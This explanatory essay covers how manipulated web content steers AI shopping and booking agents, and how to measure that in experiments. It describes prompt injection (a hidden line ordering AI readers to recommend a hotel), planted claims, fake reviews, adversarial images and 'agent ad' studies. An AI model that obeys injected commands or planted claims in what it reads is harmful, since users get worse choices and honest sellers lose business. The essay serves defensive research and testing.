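# Manipulated content and the choices of AI agents: testing, harm and protection

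## How an AI agent chooses, and how others can change its choice

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task for a user. Agents now search for products, hotels and flights, compare what they find and recommend an option, and some also book and pay. Nearly everything an agent reads during this work comes from other people, many of whom earn money if the agent picks their offer. Hotels write their own descriptions, sellers choose their own photographs, anyone can put up a web page, and many sites let anyone leave a review.

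Manipulated content is text or images that someone has altered to make an agent choose an option for reasons other than how well it serves the user. It resembles older problems such as fake reviews and search-engine spam, but a language model responds to different cues than a person does, and it may act before anyone has looked at the alternatives.

### One booking, from request to payment

Suppose a user asks an agent for a quiet double room in Lyon for two nights, within ten minutes' walk of the station, for under €180 a night and with free cancellation. The agent starts from the user's words, the developer's standing instructions and perhaps stored notes on the user's preferences. Outsiders cannot normally write any of these, but the notes are a weak spot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that text from a web page can end up in a model's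 memory and carry over into later sessions.

When the agent then searches, a search engine or booking site determines which hotels appear and in what order. Hotels try to influence that order through advertising and search-engine optimisation. The company behind the agent may also have an interest in the choice. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its personal agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale, and notes that Meta also gains influence over which sellers people discover.

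Next the agent opens pages. On a single hotel listing, the hotel's staff write the description and pick the photographs, guests write the reviews, and the booking site supplies the total price and the average score. A language model receives the text from all these sources as one continuous sequence. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, may also receive the photographs or a picture of the whole page.

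How much of a page an agent sees depends partly on how it shops. The fraud-prevention company Forter tracks agents' orders across its network of merchants. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026), named for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, separates agents that check out through a commerce protocol, which gives them direct access to the store's checkout, from agents that use the store's ordinary pages as a shopper would. Ordinary pages accounted for 15% of agents' orders on the network in the week of September 7, 2026, and 80% in the week of November 23. Sellers supply the product data either way, but an agent on an ordinary page can also encounter reviews, banners and anything else on the page.

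While comparing the hotels, the agent may search again if it is unsure about something, such as building works in the street or an unfamiliar certificate in a description. This second search can expose it to content from anyone with a website, not just people with an account on the booking site.

In the selection step, which comes next, the agent picks one option from several before it recommends, clicks, books or buys. Anything the agent has already read can affect this choice, so nobody needs to write anything new to influence it.

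Finally, the agent fills in the form and pays. Developers have put some of their most visible safeguards at this step. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that allows each action Muse suggests, blocks it, or refers it to the user. Muse asks for approval before it completes a purchase but finishes some "low-risk" tasks alone, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. OpenAI's agent, Dots, can pay through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. The user checks the item, the total and the card, and confirms each purchase by face or fingerprint. Neither the merchant nor the agent receives the real card number, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026).

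These are sensible protections for the user's money, but they all come after the agent has made its selection. A user who checks the item, the total and the card can confirm that the payment is in order, but can't tell from this whether the agent passed over a better hotel, or which sentence on which page led it to do so.

Most of the outsiders in this booking are content-only attackers, meaning they can change only their own listing, page or review, and not the model, the user's request or the site. Examples include a hotel owner with a login to the booking site and a guest with a grudge.

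### Honest optimisation, planted claims and prompt injection

The hotel owner can make an agent more likely to choose the hotel in several ways, some of which help the user. If the hotel really is six minutes from the station and has soundproof windows, the owner can add both facts to the description. This is honest optimisation, which means giving agents true, relevant information in a form they can use. Forter similarly advises merchants to provide structured product data, and prices and stock information that agents can parse.

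The owner could instead write that travellers voted the hotel the quietest in Lyon, when no such vote took place. This is a planted claim, a false or unsupported statement presented as ordinary information, with no command to the agent. Or the owner could hide a line in the page that orders any AI system reading it to recommend the hotel. This is a prompt injection, a command hidden in content for an agent to read and obey. Greshake and colleagues found that such a line works even when it is invisible to people, because the model reads the page's text and not its appearance.

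Honest optimisation can be hard to distinguish from manipulation. Generative engine optimisation means editing content so that AI systems mention it or rank it more highly, and it can be honest or manipulative. One seller may add a true statistic because users need it, while another adds a true but irrelevant one because models favour pages with numbers. Only the second seller is manipulating the choice, but the resulting texts may look similar, and it is often impossible to tell from the text alone which seller wrote it.

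*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much a true statement can influence a model's choice. The researchers gave models lists of seven items to rank: beauty products, supplements, job postings or rental listings. One item in each list carried a truthful assurance that it was free of something whose name the researchers had invented. The assurance alone had very little effect. When the researchers added a simulated search result linking the invented thing to harm, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to rank the item higher, and rivals without the assurance lower, in most of the four categories. For GPT 5.4 and the Grok models, the search result tended to make no difference or to lower the item's chances.

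The search result was a planted claim. The listing contained nothing false and no commands, and it did not mention a competitor. Davidson and colleagues use the term "agent ad" for this kind of content, which is designed to steer an AI agent as an advertisement steers a person. They did not plant pages on the live web, so the experiment does not show how often a real search would return such a page. In the experiment, the Claude models often searched for the unknown term unprompted, and each vendor's stronger model generally searched more than its weaker one.

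Much of the security work on agents concerns prompt injection, where the attacker replaces the user's goal with another. In the invented-substance case, the agent keeps the user's goal. It looks up a term it does not know, leans towards caution, and gives a clear recommendation, all of which developers want. A filter that searches for injected instructions finds none, and the final answer looks like ordinary advice. The user may still end up with a worse product. In the Lyon booking, an agent following only the user's instructions could choose a room above a tram line for someone who asked for quiet, because of an invented vote.

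One response is a corroboration requirement, which instructs an agent to find independent support for a claim before acting on it. This would probably catch the invented vote. It works less well against an invented word, because nobody else has written about the word and the attacker's pages have no competition in the search results. Davidson and colleagues doubt that anyone could afford to check at scale whether other pages support a source.

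### Reliable choices and fair ones

Manipulation can make an AI agent's choice less reliable and less fair to sellers. A choice is reliable if it serves the user's request and is based on true information. It is fair if equally good offers have an equal chance of being chosen. A choice can meet one standard but not the other, as an invented example shows.

Hotels A and B both cost €150, are quiet, stand six minutes from the station and offer free cancellation. A thousand users send an agent the same request. The chance rate, which is how often an option would win if the agent picked at random, is 1/n among n options. Here it is one half, so each hotel could expect about 500 bookings. But the agent has a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, and the booking site always lists A first, so A gets all 1,000 bookings. The choices are reliable, because every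 user gets a room that meets the request, but B loses about 500 bookings for reasons unrelated to its rooms.

In the opposite case, the agent has no bias and splits the bookings evenly between hotels A and B. But both hotels ended free cancellation last month and the site still shows the old terms, so all 1,000 users have booked a room that doesn't meet their request.

Suppose, finally, that B plants the claim about the vote and gets all the bookings. B is in fact quiet, so the users sleep well. The choice still fails the test of reliability, because it rests on false information, and the same claim would have worked equally well for a hotel above the tram line. A study that measured only user satisfaction would miss this.

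Choosing almost at random between equal hotels matters for fairness to sellers because one agent can serve a very large number of people. For a single user, it hardly matters how the agent breaks a tie. Human shoppers have different quirks, which partly cancel out, but copies of one model are likely to share the same ones. Muse alone placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November 2026. At that scale, a habit of preferring the first listing starts to affect which sellers stay in business.

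### History: from fake film ratings to product ranking, 2004–2024

Sellers tried to manipulate automated recommendations long before language models. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) studied systems that suggest films based on ratings by people with similar taste. They added up to 100 fake users to a data set of about a million ratings by 7,463 real users of the site MovieLens. The fake users gave ordinary ratings to most films and top ratings to a few target films. With one common algorithm, 100 fake users produced a nineteen-fold increase in how often the target films appeared in people's top 40 recommendations. A second algorithm, which compared films instead of users, was much less affected.

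Two of their side results remain useful. The system's average error barely changed under attack, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would have noticed nothing. The apparent effect of an attack also depended on the measure used. On the more resistant algorithm, the cruder attack shifted predicted ratings by less than a tenth of a point, which looks negligible, yet the target films appeared in top-40 lists two to three times as often. Attack success rates in current work on agents have the same problem, because each is the share of trials that meet a study's own definition of success, and the definitions differ.

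Greshake and colleagues examined the problem in language models in 2023, when they introduced indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an attacker places a malicious prompt on a web page or in an email for someone else's model to retrieve. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would type the prompt into the system. The attack is possible because a model that reads outside text does not reliably separate data from instructions. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it on Bing's chat system, among others, and their list of threats already included undisclosed advertising and hiding particular sources.

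Aggarwal and colleagues described a milder version of the idea in *GEO* (2023, presented at a conference in 2024) and named it generative engine optimisation. They reported that changes such as adding citations, quotations and statistics could raise a source's visibility in AI-written answers by up to 40%. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) observes that most later research has kept the pool of candidate documents fixed. That research therefore measures an edit's effect after a system has retrieved the page, and leaves out the search stage, where most pages are eliminated. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), researchers published rewritten product pages for 80 fictional brands on the open web to see how AI search systems would rank them.

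In 2024 Kumar and Lakkaraju, and separately Nestaas and colleagues, studied the case closest to the hotel booking, in which a language model recommends products and a seller edits text to move one of them up. The seller wants to make a sale and doesn't need the user's passwords, so the aim is narrower than most of those Greshake and colleagues had listed.

### How widely agents shop and book in late 2026

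Consumer agents that can buy things came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on September 8, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people had set it up by October 21. Osmonbekov reports that a quarter of them used it daily; shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. By December 7 Muse had reached the European Union, where Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) gives booking a ski weekend in the French Alps as an example of what it can do.

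OpenAI launched Dots in September for Pro subscribers only. On December 2 it extended them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The example tasks it lists include watching for apartments that fit a budget and finding a better internet deal. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that, according to OpenAI, Dots can also make travel arrangements.

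Orders placed by AI agents have grown quickly from a very small base. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders between November 26 and 30 as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Over the preceding 90 days, travel was the most expensive category, at $509 an order. But agents placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, according to Manic (2026) in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*.

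As that title indicates, far more people let AI help them choose than let it pay. Agents also mostly browse. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 85% of the agent requests that the security company HUMAN recorded in October went to product and search pages. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that Cyber Monday visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% on the year before, and that these visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. Adobe's figures count people who clicked on a link, so a person still placed the order, often after an AI system had narrowed the options. Counts of agent orders therefore greatly understate how many purchases manipulated content could affect.

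## Measuring what an agent picks before anyone tampers

The effect of tampering is the difference between how often an agent picks an option with it and without it, so a tester needs to measure the agent's ordinary choices too. Suppose a tester adds an invented award to one of eight hotel listings, sends an agent the same request 100 times, and sees it book that hotel 40 times. That is well above the chance rate of 12.5%, but the agent may already have been booking the hotel 38 times in 100 before the tester added the award, because the hotel was cheap or came first on the page.

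Running the agent on an ordinary page would give a starting rate but would not explain it, because attributes on a real booking site are correlated. The site may put well-reviewed hotels near the top, and those hotels may also charge more, so an agent that keeps booking the top hotel could be responding to its position, reviews or price. To separate these effects, the tester makes several hundred versions of the page. In each version, the tester shuffles the hotels' positions, randomly raises or lowers their prices and ratings, and randomly assigns badges. If the agent still picks hotels in the top row more often, position is the cause, because on average nothing else about those hotels differs.

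### The ACES mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, applied this method to online shopping. Their test environment, ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), connects a vision-language model to a mock shop. The agent searches for a type of product, receives a screenshot of a single results page, explains its reasoning and adds one item to the cart. The page shows eight products in two rows of four, each with a title, price, rating and number of reviews, and some with a badge. The products come from Amazon and span eight categories, including toilet paper, staplers and washing machines. The researchers deliberately kept the request vague, telling the agent to find a good product of the given type for a typical person.

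The figures below come from the October 2025 version of the study. Most are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so the exact numbers probably don't describe the agents people use now, but they give an idea of how large such effects can be.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers changed only the positions of the products, 1,000 times per category, and counted what each model bought. The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some others. The product bought most often also differed between models, so a seller's share of sales before any tampering depends on which agent customers use.

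### Tests with one correct answer

The instruction tests checked whether an agent could read the page and follow a simple request. Each request fitted exactly one product, such as the only pink stapler, the only Colgate toothpaste or the only fitness watch within a $25 budget. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials.

In other tests, agents chose among eight copies of the same product that differed only in price or only in rating. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. When one copy was 1% cheaper, the older models did worst: Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 63.7% of trials and GPT-4o in 25.8%. GPT-4.1 missed it in 9.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1% or less. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did worse on ratings. When one copy was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose another copy in 28.7% of trials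 and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes.

The researchers also read the explanations that the models gave when they failed. Some models had treated all eight copies as identical. Others had noticed the best offer but rejected it, either for no stated reason or because they thought the low price was a display error or preferred the "standard" price. These explanations may not be the real causes of the choices. Whatever the cause, if an agent overlooks the better-rated copy in 15% of trials when nobody is interfering, someone who later tests manipulation should not attribute those mistakes to an attacker.

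### The conditional logit model

When products differ in several ways, there is usually no single correct answer, so Allouah and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, using about 500 randomised scenarios per category. They multiplied each price by a random factor, which left about two thirds of prices between 74% and 135% of the original. They moved each rating by up to 80% of its distance from five stars, so a product rated 4.5 could land anywhere between 4.1 and 4.9. They varied the number of reviews even more widely. They also tagged between one and four products as "Sponsored", gave another an "Overall Pick" badge, which stands for the shop's endorsement, and added a notice to another that only a few were left.

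They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives each product in each scenario a score, its utility U:

U = β₁·position + β₂·badge + β₃·ln(price) + β₄·ln(reviews) + β₅·rating + θ + ε

The terms are as follows.

- β₁·position is a bonus or penalty for the row and column in which the product appears, relative to the bottom row and the rightmost column.
- β₂·badge is an amount that applies only if the product carries a badge, with a separate coefficient for each of the three kinds.
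- β₃·ln(price) and β₄·ln(reviews) use logarithms, so that a 10% change counts equally for a cheap product and an expensive one.
- β₅·rating is the weight on the star rating.
- θ is a fixed amount for each product. It covers whatever stays the same across scenarios, such as the brand and the title.
- ε is random noise, which stands for the part of the choice that the other terms cannot predict.

The model assumes that the agent picks the product with the highest U. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the probability of picking product j has a simple form, where V is U without the noise:

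P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V₈)]

A coefficient is easier to interpret as a change in probability. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient of the "Overall Pick" badge was 1.060. If the agent chooses a product 10% of the time without the badge, the product's odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Adding 1.060 to its utility multiplies the odds by exp(1.060), or 2.89, which raises them to 0.321. The probability with the badge is therefore 0.321/1.321, or 24.3%.

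The same badge would raise a product's share from 50% to 74%, but from 1% to only 2.8%. The gain in percentage points differs across all three cases even though the coefficient is the same. Two studies can therefore find very different gains from the same manipulation only because their target products started from different shares.

The formula also assumes that when one product gains, all its rivals lose the same fraction of their share. In the worked example, a rival at 30% would fall to about 25%, whether or not it was a close substitute. Real agents may not behave this way, so a tester who cares about a particular seller's losses should measure them directly.

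Economists have long used models of this family to study human shoppers, and the same methods can be applied to bookings. *PriceBench* (2026) estimates price sensitivity, willingness to pay and brand preference for 28 language models from the bookings they make. Much of the earlier work with such methods used language models as stand-ins for human respondents, whereas *PriceBench* studies the language model as the buyer, which is also the role that matters for manipulation.

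### Positions and badges

All three models preferred the top row, but each favored a different column. The coefficients imply that, among eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner about 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often choose the second product in the top row (about 27%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third (about 20%). So a shop cannot sell one slot as the best for every agent, and a tester who keeps the target listing in a fixed place could see a large effect with one model and none with another.

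Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment without screenshots. The agent received the same eight products as a text list, much as it would through a direct connection to a shop's catalogue. The table gives a product's new probability of selection after one change, starting from 10%.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4, page | GPT-4.1, page | Gemini 2.5 Flash, page | Claude Sonnet 4, list | GPT-4.1, list | Gemini 2.5 Flash, list |
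|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| "Sponsored" tag added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% | 22.7% | 25.7% | 16.4% |
| Moved from bottom row to top row, or from last to first in the list | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 45.3% | 24.6% | 14.1% |

Models therefore show position bias when they read text as well as images. In the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first place strongly and later places less and less. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first place and, less strongly, the third and fifth. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third place most, and its preference for first over last was too uncertain to count as an effect. Agents that buy through a commerce protocol can also have a position bias, because the products still have to be listed in some order.

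The badges had even larger effects in the list than on the page. The researchers assigned them at random, so an "Overall Pick" badge in this shop was unrelated to quality, but on the page it more than quadrupled the chance that Gemini 2.5 Flash would select a product. On a real site, the badge may be informative, and trusting it may be reasonable. The notice that few items were left had little effect on the page, and where it had any, it mostly made the agents less likely to select the product.

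The penalty for "Sponsored" tags applies to a product that stays in the same place, but sellers normally buy advertising to get a better place. If a sponsored product moves from the bottom row to the top, Claude Sonnet 4's chance of choosing it still rises from 10% to about 25%, because the gain from position far exceeds the penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain and the penalty nearly cancel out.

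As expected, agents favored lower prices, and about as strongly as human shoppers did in earlier estimates. With either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a 10% price cut would raise a product's chance of being picked from 10% to just under 12%. An extra 0.1 of rating would raise it considerably more with every model. The coefficients behind these estimates also show how much a seller could raise the price without losing sales, which helps in estimating harm. They suggest that ratings deserve particular attention in manipulation tests, because even a small change in rating can affect what an agent picks.

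### Telling the agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues instructed agents not to be influenced by where a product appears, but this did not remove the bias. On the page, the coefficient for the top row fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1. It fell further for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.66 to 0.42. In the text list, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the first place hardly changed.

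Telling the models what the user wanted had more influence. When the researchers added that the user was price sensitive, the weight on price became three to six times as large on the page. The "Overall Pick" badge lost nearly all its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Both models still favored the top row, though about half as strongly as before. In the text list, GPT-4.1 no longer favored the first position.

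I take it that part of what looks like bias is the agent's way of filling in a vague request.

Position and badges affect an agent's choice most when the user has given it few other criteria. A baseline for the Lyon booking should use the whole request, including the price limit and walking distance, because the results could be very different if the request were only "a good hotel in Lyon".

### How long a baseline lasts

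While the study was under way, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. Allouah and colleagues tested both versions in the same shop. The most often chosen office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one fitness watch and one brand of washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share, although no seller had changed anything. The final version preferred products in the top row, which the preview version had slightly avoided.

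A smaller change occurred in one model whose name stayed the same. The researchers repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient for the top row had risen from 0.34 to 0.66.

A tester who measures the baseline in one month and the manipulated listing in the next could mistake a change like this for the effect of an attack. The safer design mixes untampered and manipulated trials in the same run, with the same model version and settings. This requires more trials, since about half of them use untampered pages.

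### What honest rewriting can do

Sellers can also change their share of an agent's purchases without manipulating anyone, and a baseline should measure this too. Allouah and colleagues first recorded an agent's purchases over 200 trials per category, then randomly picked one product that had made at least some sales. They gave GPT-4.1 the role of the seller's assistant and showed it a screenshot of the page, the product's features and its competitors' sales. It had to suggest a better title without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The researchers swapped in the new title and repeated the 200 trials with the same product arrangements.

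The average gain was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In 75% of the combinations of category and model, the share did not change significantly. In the other 25%, it rose by 9 to 24 points.

A leather-look desk pad made one of the large gains. Its new title called it "Large", moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" forward and dropped some repetition. The share of trials in which GPT-4.1 bought the pad rose by 21.8 percentage points, compared with about 5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the features were real, and a buyer could reasonably want to see them early in the title. But the pad itself had not changed, so rival products lost sales to a better-worded listing.

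With 200 trials before the rewrite and 200 after, a product that starts at the chance rate must gain roughly six points for the change to be statistically significant, or somewhat less because the arrangements were identical. Some of the 75% with no significant change may well have made real gains of a few points. The experiment also tested only one rewrite by one seller, and the gains could shrink if all eight sellers did the same.

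Given these results, if a planted claim raises a hotel's share by five points, the gain may come entirely from clearer wording, which an honest rewrite could also provide. Empty praise may have a larger effect than a false claim or an honest rewrite. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), it shifted picks by about 43 points when agents chose between two software tools. A good control for a planted claim is therefore a true sentence of similar length and tone in the same place.

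### Newer models and more reasoning

In a later poster, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues on the ACES team repeated the work on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. As before, position effects differed between models, sponsored tags hurt a product's chances of being chosen, the platform's endorsement greatly improved them, and rewritten descriptions sometimes produced large gains. This makes it less likely that the 2025 results were quirks of three particular models, though the sizes of the effects may have changed.

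In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) give a reason to expect such changes. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared the results with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did. They were generally less likely to inspect listings further down, though this effect was weaker than in people. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern not found in people.

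Position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort also reduced the disadvantage of the middle places for every model that had shown it. ACES turned reasoning off, on the grounds that shoppers want quick answers, so its position effects may be near the largest that the same models would show at any reasoning setting. The two studies don't contradict each other, but a description of a model's position bias is incomplete without the reasoning setting. Companies that run agents for millions of users also have a financial reason to keep that setting low.

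### Details that the agent never opens

In ACES, everything the agent needs is on the screen. On most real sites, it has to open pages to find the details, and it may decide not to. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Wadi and Ma examined this. Eight models chose between coffee products in a test environment called Tool-Lab, where they had to request each piece of information separately. The correct answer was the product with the lowest price per unit of weight, which an agent can only find by looking up both the price and the weight of each package.

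The researchers varied the wording of the goal and the cost of each inspection. With a vague goal and free inspection, the models chose the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions on average. When each inspection had a simulated cost of $10, this fell to 29%. With a goal that explicitly asked for the lowest price per weight, the models chose it in 94% of sessions when inspection was free and 83% when it cost $10. When the goal was vague and inspection cost $10, the models often skipped the package weight and the cents, which Tool-Lab stored separately from the dollars. Since no real shop does that, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field, and models could still skip the weight.

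A fee of $10 per look is far more than anyone could save on a packet of coffee, so an agent that doesn't check the weight, to avoid the fee, may be acting sensibly. The drop to 29% is therefore poor evidence of how often agents miss bargains in real shops, where looking takes only some time and computation. The effect of the wording is more informative, because the same fee applied under both goals and the models mostly kept looking when the user had said exactly what to look for.

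A manipulation test should record which details the agent opened as well as what it chose. If an agent picks a hotel room above a tram line, it may have believed a false claim that the room is quiet, or it may never have opened the reviews that mention the trams. The booking is the same in both cases, but a better check on claims would help only in the first.

### What a one-page shop leaves out

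Allouah and colleagues acknowledge the main omissions of ACES. The agent doesn't read reviews, scroll, compare several pages or go back to a product it has already seen. It names its chosen product instead of clicking through a purchase, and it has no information about the user's history. The missing reviews are probably the most serious gap for studying manipulation, because many content-only attackers can write in reviews and on outside web pages.

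The simplicity was deliberate. On a full website, an agent may fail to buy the best product because it couldn't scroll to it, and such failures are hard to separate from its preferences. *WebMall* (2025) uses more realistic tasks despite this difficulty. Its agents search across several shops, look for the cheapest offer or a substitute, and complete the checkout. Some agents have a memory for storing the offers they find. Others have only a record of their actions, so they may make a bad purchase because they forgot an offer.

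A middle option is to randomise the details of a fuller site. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) does this with ABxLab, a tool that intercepts a web page on its way to the agent and changes a price or a rating, or adds a persuasive message. It works on existing websites, so the tester need not build a shop. The agent has each product open in its own tab and must choose the best. According to the MIT Media Lab, the researchers ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 models and compared the agents with people.

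However, the instructions tell the agent to visit every tab and store all useful information. This makes the choices easier to compare, but it stops the agent from deciding for itself what to open, which is the behaviour Wadi and Ma observed. To find out what the hotel agent would do in Lyon, a tester has to leave that decision to the agent and run many more trials, because the agent will read different things each time.

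## Designing a manipulation test and reading its success rate

After measuring a baseline, a tester can alter one listing and see whether the agent picks it more often. The result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the comparison. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a description so that a language model ranks it higher. For one method, StealthRank, the researchers scored the same edited texts twice on the same model. StealthRank's own evaluation script gave an average gain of 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a move from last place to first. The benchmark's script gave 0.05. The scripts differed in prompt format, query wording and how they handled product order. The researchers did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which one mattered.

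Before the first trial, a tester should decide what the attacker may change, what the attacker may observe, which options the agent will choose between, which controls to run and what counts as success.

### What the attacker may change

For the Lyon booking, the natural choice is to let the attacker control one listing, page or review, because a content-only attacker controls nothing else. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) let the attacker edit one web page that already mentioned the business, and the edits could include false statements. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) let the attacker only post fake reviews. A quarter of the reviews on the page were fake in their main experiments, which would be hard to achieve on a busy listing, but a smaller test with only four fake reviews among 120 gave similar results. A test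 that uses fake reviews should report what share of the reviews they make up.

A manipulation test should also limit how strange the content may look to people, since a seller whose listing puts off human customers loses money. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) changed each colour value in one product photo by at most 8 steps out of 255, which most people would not notice. They also tried writing "Choose this product" on the photo, but only for comparison, because any visitor to the shop would see it.

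### What the attacker may observe

An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that define it, can calculate which edits will raise a listing's score. An attacker without them may still be able to send requests to the system, see what it picks and revise the listing. Some attackers can do neither. For consumer agents, a sensible default is to assume that the attacker can send requests, because any seller can sign up to use the agent. Assuming that the attacker has the weights is realistic when a company builds its agent on a model that anyone can download.

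A test that gives the attacker full access to the weights is not always a worst case. In the tests by Nimase and colleagues, attackers with the weights did not know the instructions that the ranking system gave its model, and their edits gained at most 0.031. An attacker who could only query the deployed system gained 0.179. A report should therefore state whether the attacker knew the instructions.

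What the attacker knows about the competing options also matters. In *TRAP*, Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025) altered images so that a vision-language model would choose them, without using the model's weights. But their attacker could see the competing images and query the model repeatedly while adjusting the target image. A hotel owner cannot know which rivals a user's agent will find. Seip and Hein drew the competing products at random from images they had not used to prepare the attack, which is harder for the attacker and closer to a real shop.

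### Which options compete

Kang and colleagues started from deliberately unattractive images, and Caville and colleagues preferred businesses missing from the model's original answer as targets. Weak targets leave plenty of room for improvement, and the user has most to lose when the agent is manipulated into choosing one. Tests on them are less informative about whether a decent hotel could overtake a slightly better one. Nimase and colleagues used every item in every list as the target once, 729 in all. This takes many more trials, but the tester can't influence the result by picking a convenient target.

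The success rate also depends on how good the competing options are. A nudge that makes an agent choose one hotel over an equally good one may be too weak to make it book a room above a tram line for a user who asked for quiet. A tester should run both cases and report them separately, since the first mainly measures unfairness to sellers and the second measures harm to users.

In either case, the order of the items must vary. Nimase and colleagues put each list into ten random orders and used the same ten for the original and edited versions, so the two versions in each comparison differed only in the edit.

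### Which controls to run

The basic control is the untampered page. Caville and colleagues replayed their original pages 160 times, and the target never reached first place. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the times it reached first place after an edit.

To isolate the effect of a false safety warning, Zendel and colleagues put different fake reviews in the same place on the page. The agent chose the target in 60.4% of queries when the reviews reported a safety hazard at rival firms and recommended the target. It did so in 8.2% when the reviews accused the rivals of unethical conduct, 6.8% when they only praised the target, and 0.7% when there were no planted reviews. Praise thus accounts for roughly six points of the increase, and the hazard for most of the rest. The researchers ran the praise and untampered controls on three models and the other two conditions on four,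 so the exact differences are uncertain, but the gap is much too large to be explained by the extra model.

For an altered photo, the equivalent control is the photo run through the same image generator without steering towards a higher score, as Kang and colleagues did. A test that finds no effect needs a different control, a manipulation known to work, to show that it could have detected an effect. Seip and Hein used a photo with "Choose this product" written on it, which raised the average selection rate from 20.7% to 35.5%.

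### What counts as success

The measure should match what the agent does for the user. If the agent books a hotel, the tester should count bookings, and if it returns a shortlist, the tester should record ranks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025, unrelated to the image study) points out that some security benchmarks score a whole sequence of actions. In such a test, an attack can be scored as a failure because the agent failed to complete the checkout, even though the manipulation had already changed its choice.

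**Selection rate.** For R trials, the selection rate is

s = (number of trials in which the agent picks the target) / R

The effect of the manipulation is s with the altered content minus s with the control.

**Normalised rank gain.** For a list of L items, Nimase and colleagues define

NRG = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

Each rank is the median over the ten orders. A target that the model leaves out gets rank L + 1, and the result cannot go above 1 or below −1. A hotel that rises from seventh to third among ten gains 4/9, or 0.44. A hotel that rises from fifth to first gains the same amount, but only this second hotel gets the booking if the agent books its top choice.

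**Entry into the top k.** Two measures deal with this problem:

Success@k = share of targets with rank after ≤ k

Promote@k = share of targets with rank before > k and rank after ≤ k

Success@k also counts targets that were already in the top k. In the benchmark, 9% of targets ranked first before any edit. After one style of rewriting, 31% ranked first, but the rewriting had moved only 22% of targets there.

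**Success from end to end.** Manipulated content has no effect if the agent never reads it, so

end-to-end success = P(page retrieved) × P(target wins, given that the page is retrieved)

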